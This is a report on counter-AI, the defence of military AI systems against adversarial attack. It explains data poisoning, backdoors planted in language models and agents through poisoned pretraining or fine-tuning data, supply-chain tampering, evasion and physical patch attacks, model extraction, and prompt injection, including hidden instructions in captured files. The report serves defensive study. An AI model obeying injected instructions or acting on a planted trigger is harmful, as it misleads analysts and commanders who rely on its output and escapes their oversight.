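# Counter-AI strategy: building defence against adversarial attack into military AI from the start

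## What does counter-AI mean, and where did the call for it come from?

Counter-AI is a military term for measures to defeat or manipulate an opponent's artificial intelligence, and also for measures to protect one's own. Lt. Gen. Edward Cardon of the US Army asked "Do we need a counter-AI strategy?" at a conference of the unmanned-vehicle industry on 7 February 2018. Cardon ran the Army's Office of Business Transformation and, according to C4ISRNET's *Does the US Army need a strategy to counter AI?*, also led the task force then setting up Army Futures Command, the headquarters responsible for modernising the service. He offered the question as food for thought, but Army Times (2018) reported that he thought it naive to suppose that nobody would find a counter to what the Army built. He wanted the Army to think about that while it was building AI, "not as an afterthought".

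Cardon's example was the active protection system, which the Army was about to put on combat vehicles. It senses an incoming munition and deflects it before a person could realise that anyone had fired. Cardon pointed out that processors had become fast enough to do this, while human brains are not. He expected AI to go further by tracing a shot to its source and aiming a weapon at the shooter. An intelligence analyst who doubts a photograph can ask for another, but a vehicle crew has no time to check whether a protection system has misread a rocket, so any safeguard against deception must already be in the system.

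Cardon's evidence that AI can be deceived came from image recognition research, which showed that changing a few pixels in a picture can stop a program from identifying what the picture shows. He cited no case of an opponent doing this to an Army system, but he worried about what would follow if the Army built target recognition on the same technology. He also doubted that commercial AI would carry over easily to war, and left open who would do the extra work.

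### Attack and protection

People who write about counter-AI often use only one of its two senses, and they differ on which. In an opinion piece for C4ISRNET in March 2025, Chuck de Caro, a former researcher for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, called for a doctrine of "AI counter measures" against China. His proposals included polluting the data that Chinese language models draw on and burning out computer chips with microwaves. He compared polluting the data to dropping strips of aluminium foil, as British aircraft did in the Second World War to swamp German radar with false echoes. An Australian essay in The Forge similarly argues that the country's future defence depends more on breaking the adversary's AI than on building the best AI.

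In The Cipher Brief in 2025, a former leader of the CIA's digital transformation used the term in the opposite sense, describing counter-AI as a race to protect AI systems from manipulation. The essay also calls for "offensive" capabilities, but these are red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. A summary published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers both senses in suggesting that armed forces may soon be protecting their own AI while developing ways to attack the enemy's.

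This report is about protecting military AI. It discusses attacks on an opponent's AI where they help explain what a defender faces. They often do, because attack and defence rely largely on the same knowledge. Someone who has learned how to mislead a foreign image classifier has probably learned something about misleading a domestic one too.

### What there is to protect

Most of the AI in question consists of trained models. A model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Call the function f, the parameters θ and the input x. To build a model that recognises vehicles from the air, engineers collect n example images, each with a correct label y such as "tank" or "lorry". A training program then adjusts θ, a little at a time, to make the average error small:

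(1/n) · Σ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here L measures how far the model's answer for image i is from the correct label, and the sum runs over all n examples. Nobody writes a rule for what makes something a tank. The model learns whatever patterns in the examples reduce the error, and some of these may have little to do with tanks. If most of the tanks in the examples stand on sand, the model may be more likely to label an image a tank when it contains sand.

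Once the model is in service, θ normally stays fixed. For each new image x, the computer calculates f(x; θ) and returns a label, usually with a score. The model returns a label even for an image unlike anything in its training data, and a high score does not prove that the label is right. An opponent can therefore corrupt the examples before training sets θ, or change what the sensor records afterwards.

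Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, apply the same principle to text. Training sets the model's parameters by having it predict the next fragment of text in a great many documents. In use, the model continues whatever text it is given, which in a military system may include reports and web pages the user has never read.

A model seldom works alone. The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee of outside experts that advises the US Department of Defense (since 2025 the Department of War; for short, the Pentagon), divided the technology of autonomous systems into four functions: sensing, deciding, acting, and teaming with people or other machines. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, shows how such functions join up into a chain from sensor to decision. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an experiment in searching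 drone footage for objects of interest. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes the present system roughly as follows:

1. Satellites and other sensors supply imagery and data.
2. Software scans these feeds for troop movements and possible targets.
3. The system lays the results over other intelligence about enemy forces and the deployment of troops.
4. When an operator takes up a threat, the software weighs the weapons and units available against it.
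5. A commander receives a set of options and chooses.

Users can also ask Maven questions in ordinary language. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude model provided that ability, under an arrangement that was ending after a dispute over permitted uses. So one chain may contain parts from several suppliers, and the parts can change.

Each step works on the output of the one before, so a mistake near the sensor can reach the commander presented as a finding. This can happen without an enemy's involvement. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* recounts how the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system, drawing on signals intelligence and public data, led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article uses the episode to show what can go wrong when a system mixes different kinds of sources. An adversary who wanted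 to cause such an incident could exploit the same mix.

Armed forces obtain these systems through acquisition, the process that runs from stating a need to maintaining the finished product. The stages are much the same for a trained model as for a lorry, but a model differs in some ways.

| Stage | What the military does | What a trained model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | States what the system must do, and in what conditions | The conditions may or may not include an opponent who tries to deceive it |
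| Development | Chooses a supplier, who designs and builds the system | The supplier also gathers training data, and may start from a model that someone else trained |
| Test and evaluation | Checks that the system works | Good results on one set of data may not hold for another |
| Fielding | Issues the system to units and trains them | Inputs now come from places that an opponent can reach |
| Maintenance | Repairs and updates the system | Retraining changes the parameters, so earlier test results may no longer apply |

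Software does not always go through these stages in order. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven already had about 50,000 users in January 2026. The deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, did not order its conversion into a program of record, an established programme with its own place in the budget, until March. He set the end of the fiscal year as the deadline.

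### From counter-autonomy to counter-AI

The Defense Science Board's study of autonomy, which the Pentagon commissioned in November 2014 and published in June 2016, anticipated Cardon's question. The board called a system autonomous only if it could devise and choose among courses of action to reach a goal, and it called a machine that follows fixed rules without deviation automated. It named AI as the main intellectual foundation of autonomy, and its main recommendation was to adopt the technology faster.

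A few pages of the study deal with opponents' use of autonomy. The board wrote that the United States had known for years that other countries could develop cyber and electronic warfare, yet had put most of its own cyber effort into offence without giving equal attention to hardening American systems. The Pentagon was now spending large sums to "patch" them. To avoid repeating this with autonomy, the board recommended a community of specialists to develop "counter-autonomy" technology, imitation enemy systems to test it on, and a standing red team.

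The recommendation does not quite match the precedent, because the failure in cyber was a failure to protect one's own systems and the recommendation dealt mainly with defeating the enemy's. The board discussed protection elsewhere in the study, under trust and cyber security, where it asked designers to establish trustworthiness at design time and to give operators a way to check it once the system was running. It came closest to combining attack and defence when it proposed a "ladder" of red-team exercises, in which each side would use what the other had learned on the previous rung.

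On 18 June 2018, four months after Cardon spoke, the Pentagon's research chief, Michael Griffin, ordered the board to form a task force on counter-autonomy. According to Inside Defense, he asked in his memo for an assessment of the threat to US forces and the gaps in US capabilities. *Defense Science Board Counter Autonomy Report Executive Summary* (Armistead, 2020) presents the task force's finding that the government was concentrating heavily on fielding its own autonomous systems and paying very little attention to countering those of others. Defence against drones was the one major exception. By this time, protecting one's own autonomous systems was called "counter-counter autonomy". The task force wanted the Pentagon to consider the integrity of every component over a system's life cycle, and to issue test guidance to match.

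The vocabulary has changed more since then than the complaint has. The 2025 Cipher Brief essay calls for security from the ground up "rather than as an afterthought", nearly the words Cardon used seven years earlier. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement of what armed forces buy. Official language in 2026 covers both senses of counter-AI. The Pentagon's AI strategy of that year seeks new ways of fighting "with and against AI-enabled capabilities", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. On protection, a 2026 research roadmap from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, prioritises the security and reliability of AI. It is based partly on a January 2026 workshop where eight AI companies and the AI chiefs of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the main research problems.

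It is debatable whether counter-AI needs a name separate from cyber security. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a foresight study made with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, holds that military AI creates no vulnerabilities fundamentally different in kind from existing cyber risks, but that the consequences differ once an alliance needs AI to see and decide. The Cipher Brief essay disagrees, and points to attacks that involve no hacking, such as a pattern on a vehicle that makes a drone misclassify it. Both have a point. Stealing a model's parameters from a server is ordinary espionage with a new target. A painted pattern is closest to camouflage. It doesn't break into any system, so a cyber security team that watches networks would have no reason to notice it.

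RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, examines how attacks on military AI could affect relations between states. The findings, set out in RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, include that such attacks may favour the offence and that it is difficult to tell a deliberate attack from an ordinary malfunction. These are reasoned judgements about what could happen, based on five scenarios rather than actual events.

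### How far armed forces now depend on AI

In 2018 Cardon was talking mostly about systems still to come. By September 2026 Maven had more than 100,000 users, twice as many as in January, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited it with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, which gives an idea of how many strikes could be affected if an opponent found a way to mislead the system. The figure does not show how much each decision relied on AI or, because many people work in parallel, how long anyone spent checking a target. It also does not show that the strikes achieved their purpose. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, argues in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

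Military use of AI has spread well beyond targeting. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI, had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026) and has about half a million heavy users (Harper, 2026). Homeland Security News Wire lists Russia, China and Israel among the other countries adopting AI systems to support military decisions.

The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A single system is easier to run, but it leaves an analyst with fewer independent systems to check when something on the screen seems wrong.

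## How can an opponent manipulate a military AI system?

An opponent can attack an AI model through its training data, the companies that supply its parts, the images and text it receives in service, and the answers it gives. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts these attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The attacker may want to stop the system working, make it give wrong answers, or make it reveal information. For generative models, the taxonomy adds misuse, which means getting a model to do something its owner has tried to prevent.

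An attacker who knows a model's training data, design and parameters can mount a white-box attack. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the model's internals and can at most send inputs and observe outputs. Many real opponents would probably fall in between. They might know which published model a supplier started from, but not the final parameters. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical. They study white-box attacks mainly to find out how a system holds up in the worst case, so a high success rate in a white-box experiment does not mean that an enemy would do as well.

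| Attack | When it happens | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data collection, training, retraining | Some of the examples | Roughly what data the developer gathers |
| Backdoor | Training, then use | Some of the examples or the model itself, and later an input that carries the trigger | The trigger |
| Supply-chain tampering | Before delivery, or during an update | A dataset, a ready-made model or a piece of training code | Which parts developers are likely to pick up |
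| Evasion | Use | What the sensor records | The parameters, or the model's answers to many queries, or a similar model |
| Model extraction | Use, or after capture | Inputs to the model, with a view of its outputs | Little at the start |
| Recovery of training data | Use, or after capture | Inputs to the model, with a view of its outputs | Often part of the data already |
| Prompt injection | Use | Text or images that a language model will read | That a language model will read them |

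### Corrupting the training data

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Nick Starck, David Bierbrauer and Paul Maxwell of the Army Cyber Institute describe how an opponent could manipulate an imaginary system that recognises enemy armoured vehicles. The system needs many pictures, taken in varying light, from different angles and in infrared as well as daylight, and analysts cannot check every one. An opponent who knows its tanks are being photographed can exploit this without touching a computer. In the article's example, it paints a red star on every vehicle it expects to be under surveillance, and the model learns to associate red stars with tanks. In wartime, the opponent sends out tanks without stars, which the system may fail to recognise. It could also paint stars on civilian vehicles so that the system mistakes them for combatants.

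The same problem arises when every tank in the training images stands on sand, but here the enemy has chosen the misleading feature. The trick would fail if the training set also included many tanks without stars, and an analyst would probably notice the stars. An analyst might miss a subtler pattern, such as a particular way of stowing equipment.

An opponent can poison a military AI system's training data even when the defender's analysts label every picture correctly. Vassilev and colleagues call this clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker controls some of the examples but not their labels. It suits a foreign army, which can change how its own tanks look but cannot normally edit the defender's files. Planting a backdoor this way typically takes more poisoned examples than it would if the attacker could also falsify the labels.

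Ordinary accuracy tests tend to reveal poisoning that makes a model worse at everything, but they may miss poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs, and a backdoor is designed to evade them. In a 2017 experiment, researchers added a small patch, the trigger, to some training images and changed the labels on those images to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into that class. The attacker needs access to the training data and later, perhaps years later, to the scene in front of the sensor. In the meantime, the model does well on every test that does not include the trigger.

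An opponent can still corrupt a system's training after delivery, because many systems go on learning. Software that detects attacks on industrial plants, for example, often retrains on readings from the plant. An attacker can imitate the signals of a faulty sensor during retraining until the detector treats a real attack as normal. An opponent would have the same opportunity with a military model that retrains on data from the field.

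### How much poison a language model needs

Language models do most of their learning in pretraining, a long first stage on text that developers collect largely from the public web. Researchers used to measure poisoned text as a percentage of that data and assumed an attacker controlled something like 0.1% of it, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic.

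The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a token being a word or part of a word. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random text. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Including variations and repeats, the team trained 72 models.

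Poisoning worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 indicates visibly broken text, and perplexity in the poisoned models rose by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had 13 billion parameters. At the older figure of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 260 million tokens to poison the largest model, roughly 600 times as many.

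The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter stage that adapts a finished model to a task. Here the backdoor made an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples when there were 100,000 clean ones as when there were 1,000. This may matter more to armed forces than the pretraining result, because a military fine-tuning set is likely to be small and to come from contractors, whom an opponent could infiltrate.

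The figure of 250 was tested only on models of up to 13 billion parameters, although ExecutiveGov, a trade site, reported that it was enough for a language model "of any size". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the leading models are much larger, and that producing gibberish is much simpler than a complex behaviour such as sending out stolen data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

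In a follow-up study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. The backdoor survived three further stages of training on clean data, which turned each model into an agent, a program that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt that contained the trigger, and counted a success if it issued the attacker's command at least once. With a trigger that looked like ordinary text, the largest agent did so on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the smaller two. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest agent did so on only 10.5%. The agents almost never issued the command without a trigger, and the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

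Most of these results used far more poison than 250 documents. But Hu and colleagues also tried much lower doses, and the largest model still issued the command some of the time when poison made up only 0.0005% of the text. That is about half a million tokens, close to the amount in the 250 documents. The attack succeeded more often on larger models, but that trend may not continue, because the largest had four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Neither study gives reason to think that a model is safe because it is large or because it learned from a great deal of clean text. The Pentagon uses commercial language models through GenAI.mil, and the developers, not the Pentagon, chose their training text.

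### Tampering in the supply chain

A contractor who builds a military model may start from a published one, add data from elsewhere and run everything through open-source code. Someone who controls any one of these parts can plant something in it without ever meeting the eventual customer. Vassilev and colleagues describe several ways:

- Large training sets often consist of lists of web addresses, not of files. An attacker who buys one of the listed domains can replace its content before the next developer downloads it.
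- An attacker can publish a useful ready-made model that contains a backdoor. Researchers have found backdoors that persist when the customer fine-tunes the model or gives it additional safety training.
- An attacker who tampers with the random numbers in a training program can make the resulting model less accurate on chosen classes.
- Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer digits, so that it fits on a small device. Researchers have made language models that behave well at full precision and badly once someone compresses them.

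The trick with compression means that a buyer who tests the full-size model and then issues the compressed version has tested the wrong thing.

Models are hard to inspect because nobody can find faults in millions of parameters by reading them, as a programmer often can with open-source code. Theoretical work suggests that an attacker could plant some backdoors that no test would ever detect, though it is not yet clear that this is practical. A record of where each part of a model came from helps to show who handled it, but cannot be used to predict how the model will behave.

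### Evasion: changing the input

Once the model is in service, the opponent turns to its inputs. An evasion attack is a search. Given a picture x with the correct label y, find a change d, no larger than e, that makes the model's error as large as possible:

maximise L( f(x + d; θ), y ) with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every pixel i

The attacker keeps the model's parameters θ fixed and changes the picture to increase the loss L, whereas training changes θ to reduce L. The limit e keeps the change inconspicuous, so a person still recognises a tank.

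A simple case shows why a small change can be enough. Suppose a recogniser multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results and answers "tank" if the total is above zero. The weights have an average size of 0.01, and some are positive and some negative. A certain picture scores +1.5, so the answer is "tank". On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attacker may change each pixel by 0.02, about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Every one of these changes lowers the score a little, and together they lower it by

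0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2.0

The new score is 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5, so the recogniser no longer reports a tank. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that the shift in the score equals the size of the change to each input, times the average size of the weights, times the number of inputs. With 100 inputs instead of 10,000, the same change would have moved the score by 0.02.

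Random noise of the same strength does far less, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each pixel is randomly made brighter or darker, the score typically moves by about 0.02, a hundredth of the change the attacker causes. A recogniser can therefore pass tests with dust, rain and a dirty lens but still fail against an opponent who chooses the direction of every change.

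An attacker who has a network's parameters can calculate how its error responds to each pixel, then change all the pixels at once in the direction that increases the error. With a single step of this kind, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misread 89.4% of a set of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were fairly large, up to a quarter of the brightness range, but people could still read the digits. On photographs, a change too small for the eye to notice altered a network's answer.

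Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple sums, but later work disputes this. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly non-linear even very close to a given picture, and more so in the direction of an attack than in a random one. So the worked example proves that having many inputs is enough to make a model vulnerable, but a particular deep network may fail for a different reason, and the attack works whichever explanation is right.

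An opponent of a real targeting system faces two obstacles that the formula leaves out. The first is that it can't set the pixels in someone else's camera directly. It can only change what the camera sees, and the change has to work at different distances, at different angles and in different light. Researchers have managed this with printed spectacle frames and with stickers on road signs. But war also gives the opponent opportunities. Elie Alhajjar of the Army Cyber Institute argues in AFCEA's *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security* that armed forces most want to send autonomous machines to places too dangerous for soldiers, which are also where the enemy has the most control over the surroundings.

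The other obstacle is knowledge of the model. An attacker who lacks its parameters can still alter a picture step by step and observe how the model's scores or labels change. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. That is easy with a commercial service open to anyone with an account, but an army seems unlikely to have the access it would need to query its enemy's targeting software this way.

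### Why attacks transfer between models

An attacker that doesn't know the details of the target model usually practises on a substitute. It trains its own model for the same task, uses its full knowledge of that model to design an evasion attack, and then tries the attack on the real target. This often works. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that models with different designs, trained on different portions of the data, often misclassify the same altered picture. Researchers have since found single patterns that cause a model to misclassify most pictures they are added to, and these patterns also carry over from one design to another.

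Unrelated models can share the same weakness. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes this to the data. Pictures contain many faint patterns that people do not notice but that help predict the label, and a tiny change can erase or reverse them. Any model trained on similar pictures is likely to learn these patterns because they reduce its error, so a change that reverses them will mislead every model that relies on them.

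In the linear example, the substitute has to be similar to the target but need not be identical. Suppose the attacker chooses the changes to suit a substitute, and nine in ten of its weights have the same sign as the target's. If all weights are the same size, nine tenths of the changes lower the target's score and one tenth raise it. The score falls by 2.0 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6, which is still enough to turn a score of +1.5 negative. If only eight in ten signs agree, the score falls by 1.2 and the attack fails.

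Other researchers attribute transfer to similar weights or similar boundaries between classes, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024). These explanations are compatible, because models that rely on the same patterns tend to draw similar boundaries. They also suggest that attacks should transfer poorly between dissimilar models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found poor transfer between models trained in different ways, such as one that learned from labelled pictures and one that learned by comparing pictures with each other. The networks tested were small, so it is too early to call this a defence.

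Keeping a model secret offers limited protection, because an attack developed on one model can also work on another. A military can classify its model's parameters, but it cannot stop an opponent from training a substitute model on photographs of the same kinds of vehicle. The opponent can easily get these photographs when the vehicles are its own tanks.

### Extracting the model and its training data

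An attacker who can observe the target's outputs can make the substitute more accurate. In the Modern War Institute article, the opponent sends different types of vehicle past the recogniser and notes which provoke a response. This takes time and may lead to the loss of vehicles, but it gradually reveals what the model classifies as a threat. Encrypting the model does not prevent this, because the attacker only needs to watch what the system does. Capturing a drone makes it easier, because the attacker can then test inputs in private. Researchers have also recovered simple networks from the electromagnetic signals that a running chip gives off.

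Vassilev and colleagues cite proofs that nobody can extract a model exactly through queries, and that even building an equivalent one is, in general, computationally prohibitive. But most attackers want only a rough copy on which to prepare an evasion attack, so extraction is often a step towards another attack.

A model's answers can also reveal what it was trained on. An unusually small error on a record suggests that the record was in the training set, so the simplest test checks whether L( f(x; θ), y ) is below a threshold. In the Modern War Institute article's example, an army trains its recogniser on secret pictures of an enemy's new weapon, and the enemy may be able to tell from the recogniser's behaviour that the weapon is no longer secret. However, the basic test requires the record itself, and the enemy is unlikely to have the photograph that a spy took. A more useful test would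 be whether the training set contained any pictures of that type. Researchers have developed attacks that do this by estimating what share of the training data has a given property.

Language models sometimes repeat parts of their training text word for word. Larger models are more prone to this, and an attacker who already has part of a passage can get more of the rest. The attacker can use the same kind of questioning to extract documents that the software supplies to the model during use. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* gives the example of a military language model that shows a user information above the user's clearance, and notes that this could happen without malicious intent.

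### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is to work on as a single stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in a document that looks like an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of language models to this mixing of instructions and material. They compare it to a decades-old database flaw, in which a program runs text that a visitor typed into a form as if it were a command.

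In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something that overrides the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts text in a web page, email or report for someone else's model to read, which requires no account on the system and no knowledge of the model's parameters. The indirect form is the greater worry for intelligence work because analysts spend much of their time on material that other people wrote, including opponents. Suppose an analyst asks an assistant to summarise a thousand captured files, and one of them contains an invisible instruction to leave out a certain unit. The analyst may get a fluent summary with no sign that anything is missing.

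Researchers have made AI assistants give false summaries, suppress sources, stop using their search tools and send a user's private data to an outside address. For some attacks on language models, a computer can search for effective wording on a model whose parameters are public, and that wording often works on closed models too. Because of this transfer, a vendor cannot rely on secret parameters to protect its model.

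Many AI assistants search a collection of documents and add the relevant ones to the prompt. An attacker who gets a document into the collection can use it to plant false facts, which is a form of data poisoning, or commands, which is prompt injection. In one study, a single document was enough for several kinds of attack. Someone checking the collection for false statements could easily miss a command, since a command is neither true nor false.

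Manipulating an agent is more dangerous because its output leads to action. An agent repeatedly prompts a language model for its next action, carries out the answer and feeds the result back in. Text from a hostile web page can therefore enter at one step and become a command at the next. Researchers have described how a malicious email could instruct an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book, spreading by itself. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that research specifically on agent security was still at an early stage.

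### Jamming, hacking and physical attack

An opponent can also disable the same system without exploiting anything the model has learned. The opponent can jam a radio link or radar with noise, hack into the computer through a flaw in its ordinary software and shut it down, or destroy the vehicle with a shell. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform to existing cyber security taxonomies.

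A rough way to tell the difference is to imagine a competent person in the model's place. If the video link is dead, neither can do the job. But a person would still recognise a tank with an odd pattern on its roof, so if the pattern fools the model, the attack must depend on something peculiar to the model. The test has exceptions, because good camouflage deceives both people and models, and a false satellite-navigation signal misleads any receiver, whether or not AI uses the result.

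Machines also respond differently from people to being shot at. Strom (2021) observes in *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a master's thesis at the US Marine Corps' staff college, that much of infantry tactics depends on suppression, which means firing at the enemy to keep their heads down. An autonomous weapon feels no fear, so a shot affects it only by damaging it. Strom concludes that armed forces will have to learn to deceive such machines. If so, the AI models that control them will become more attractive targets as autonomous weapons spread.

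An opponent can combine these methods. Stealing the model's parameters makes a white-box attack possible, and a hacker who can alter them on the server does not need to poison any data. Jamming can help an evasion attack by cutting a drone off from its operator. If it carries on by itself, the operator cannot look at the picture and notice that the drone has mistaken a tank with a pattern on its roof for a lorry.

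## Do these attacks work outside the laboratory?

In most published experiments, a researcher edits an image file and gives it straight to the model. In the field, the attacker doesn't control the camera, which may be too far away to pick up a pattern on a vehicle, on the wrong side of it, or obscured by fog. A radar may also be tracking the vehicle. The attacker probably doesn't know the model's parameters and can't rehearse against the real system. Any of these conditions can defeat an attack that almost never fails on image files.

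### Stickers on road signs

Many early physical attacks used stickers or printed posters on road signs. The reported success rates for three of them, published in 2018, 2019 and 2022, were 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% against research models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes signs that consistently deceived a commercial car's sign recognition under real driving conditions.

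Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general. They developed attacks using public sign-recognition models, then tried to hide signs from four car models without knowing what software the cars used. All four were from brands that sell well in the United States. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The other two combinations worked every time, so the low average understates the risk to an affected car.

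Unlike the research models, the cars remembered a sign from the moment they recognised it until they had driven past. To hide a sign, an attack therefore had to succeed at every moment when the car might have recognised it. If a sticker hides the sign in 90% of looks and the car gets 20 independent looks, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Making a car see a sign that isn't there is easier, because one success is enough.

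### Patches seen from the air

In the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) imagined an opponent trying to hide something valuable from American cameras, radar and radio interception, all of which feed AI. For the camera test they drove a Jeep through woodland and desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They gave the attacker full knowledge of the three detection models.

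On image files, the patches reduced detection to almost nothing. Outdoors, they could still confuse the models at low altitude, and one model marked the Jeep as two objects. They stopped working once the drone climbed above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer distinguish the pattern. The team estimated that an opponent facing real surveillance aircraft might need patches the size of football fields, which are too large to hide anything that moves. That estimate is rough, since a longer lens magnifies the pattern along with the vehicle. It also concerns distant surveillance, and a drone that dives at a truck comes much closer.

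Video helps the defender too. Zhang and colleagues calculated that even a patch that works in 99% of frames would expose the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second, which is enough to track it. This assumes that the patch fails independently in each frame. Neighbouring frames look similar, so the failures probably cluster, and the vehicle could stay hidden for longer than the calculation suggests.

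Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, had more success, and from greater heights. They put a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof and filmed it from about 40 metres above a side street and about 60 metres above a car park. In the street, the detector's confidence that an object was present fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. In the car park, it fell to 21% in one test, but only to 51% and 75% in two others. Strips laid around the car worked best on image files but did worse outdoors than the sheet on the roof. The attackers again knew the whole model.

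Simulated bad weather gave the detector little protection against the roof patch. When Woo and Lee added rain, fog, snow and changes of light to image files, the patch cut the detector's confidence by 64%, compared with 73% in the original images. These changes also reduced the detector's accuracy on cars without patches from 56 to 34 on a 100-point scale.

At short range, attacks can work very well. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked drones that follow a person by camera, typically from within 20 metres. Such a drone keeps its distance using the size of the box that its tracking model draws around the person, and it flies closer if the box shrinks. The researchers printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the model draw too small a box. In tests on a drone they had built themselves, with full knowledge of its model, the umbrella drew the drone in every time. They also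 used the umbrella to capture or crash three commercial drones whose software they did not know. An army would find it harder to practise such an attack, because it would normally have to capture an enemy drone rather than buy one.

### Infrared and radar

Patterns printed for ordinary cameras rely on colour, but a thermal camera records heat. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) notes that early infrared attacks used light bulbs and heating films, which need a power supply. Later attacks use passive materials. In *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026), researchers who knew the detector cut a calculated shape from foil-backed insulation, and a person carried it while walking towards a thermal camera.

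A detector reports an object only if its confidence is above a threshold, which the user can adjust. The researchers measured how often the shape hid the person at three thresholds:

| Distance from camera | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 100% | 92% | 10% |
| 25–35 m | 88% | 60% | 11% |
| 15–25 m | 31% | 16% | 4% |

Unlike RAND's patches, this shape worked best at long range, because up close the detector picks up more detail of the person. A defender could defeat most of the attack by lowering the threshold to 0.1, but would then get more false alarms, and in a targeting system a false alarm may mean that a civilian is mistaken for a target. The table also shows that a single success rate means little if the researchers chose the threshold.

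Heat patterns blur and drift as materials warm up or cool down. *AdvDyn* (2026) tries to avoid this with a panel of 24 electrically controlled cells. Each cell can change how strongly it radiates heat without changing its temperature, so the panel can switch patterns as the surroundings change. The panel is a prototype, but it removes one of the usual reasons for dismissing infrared attacks.

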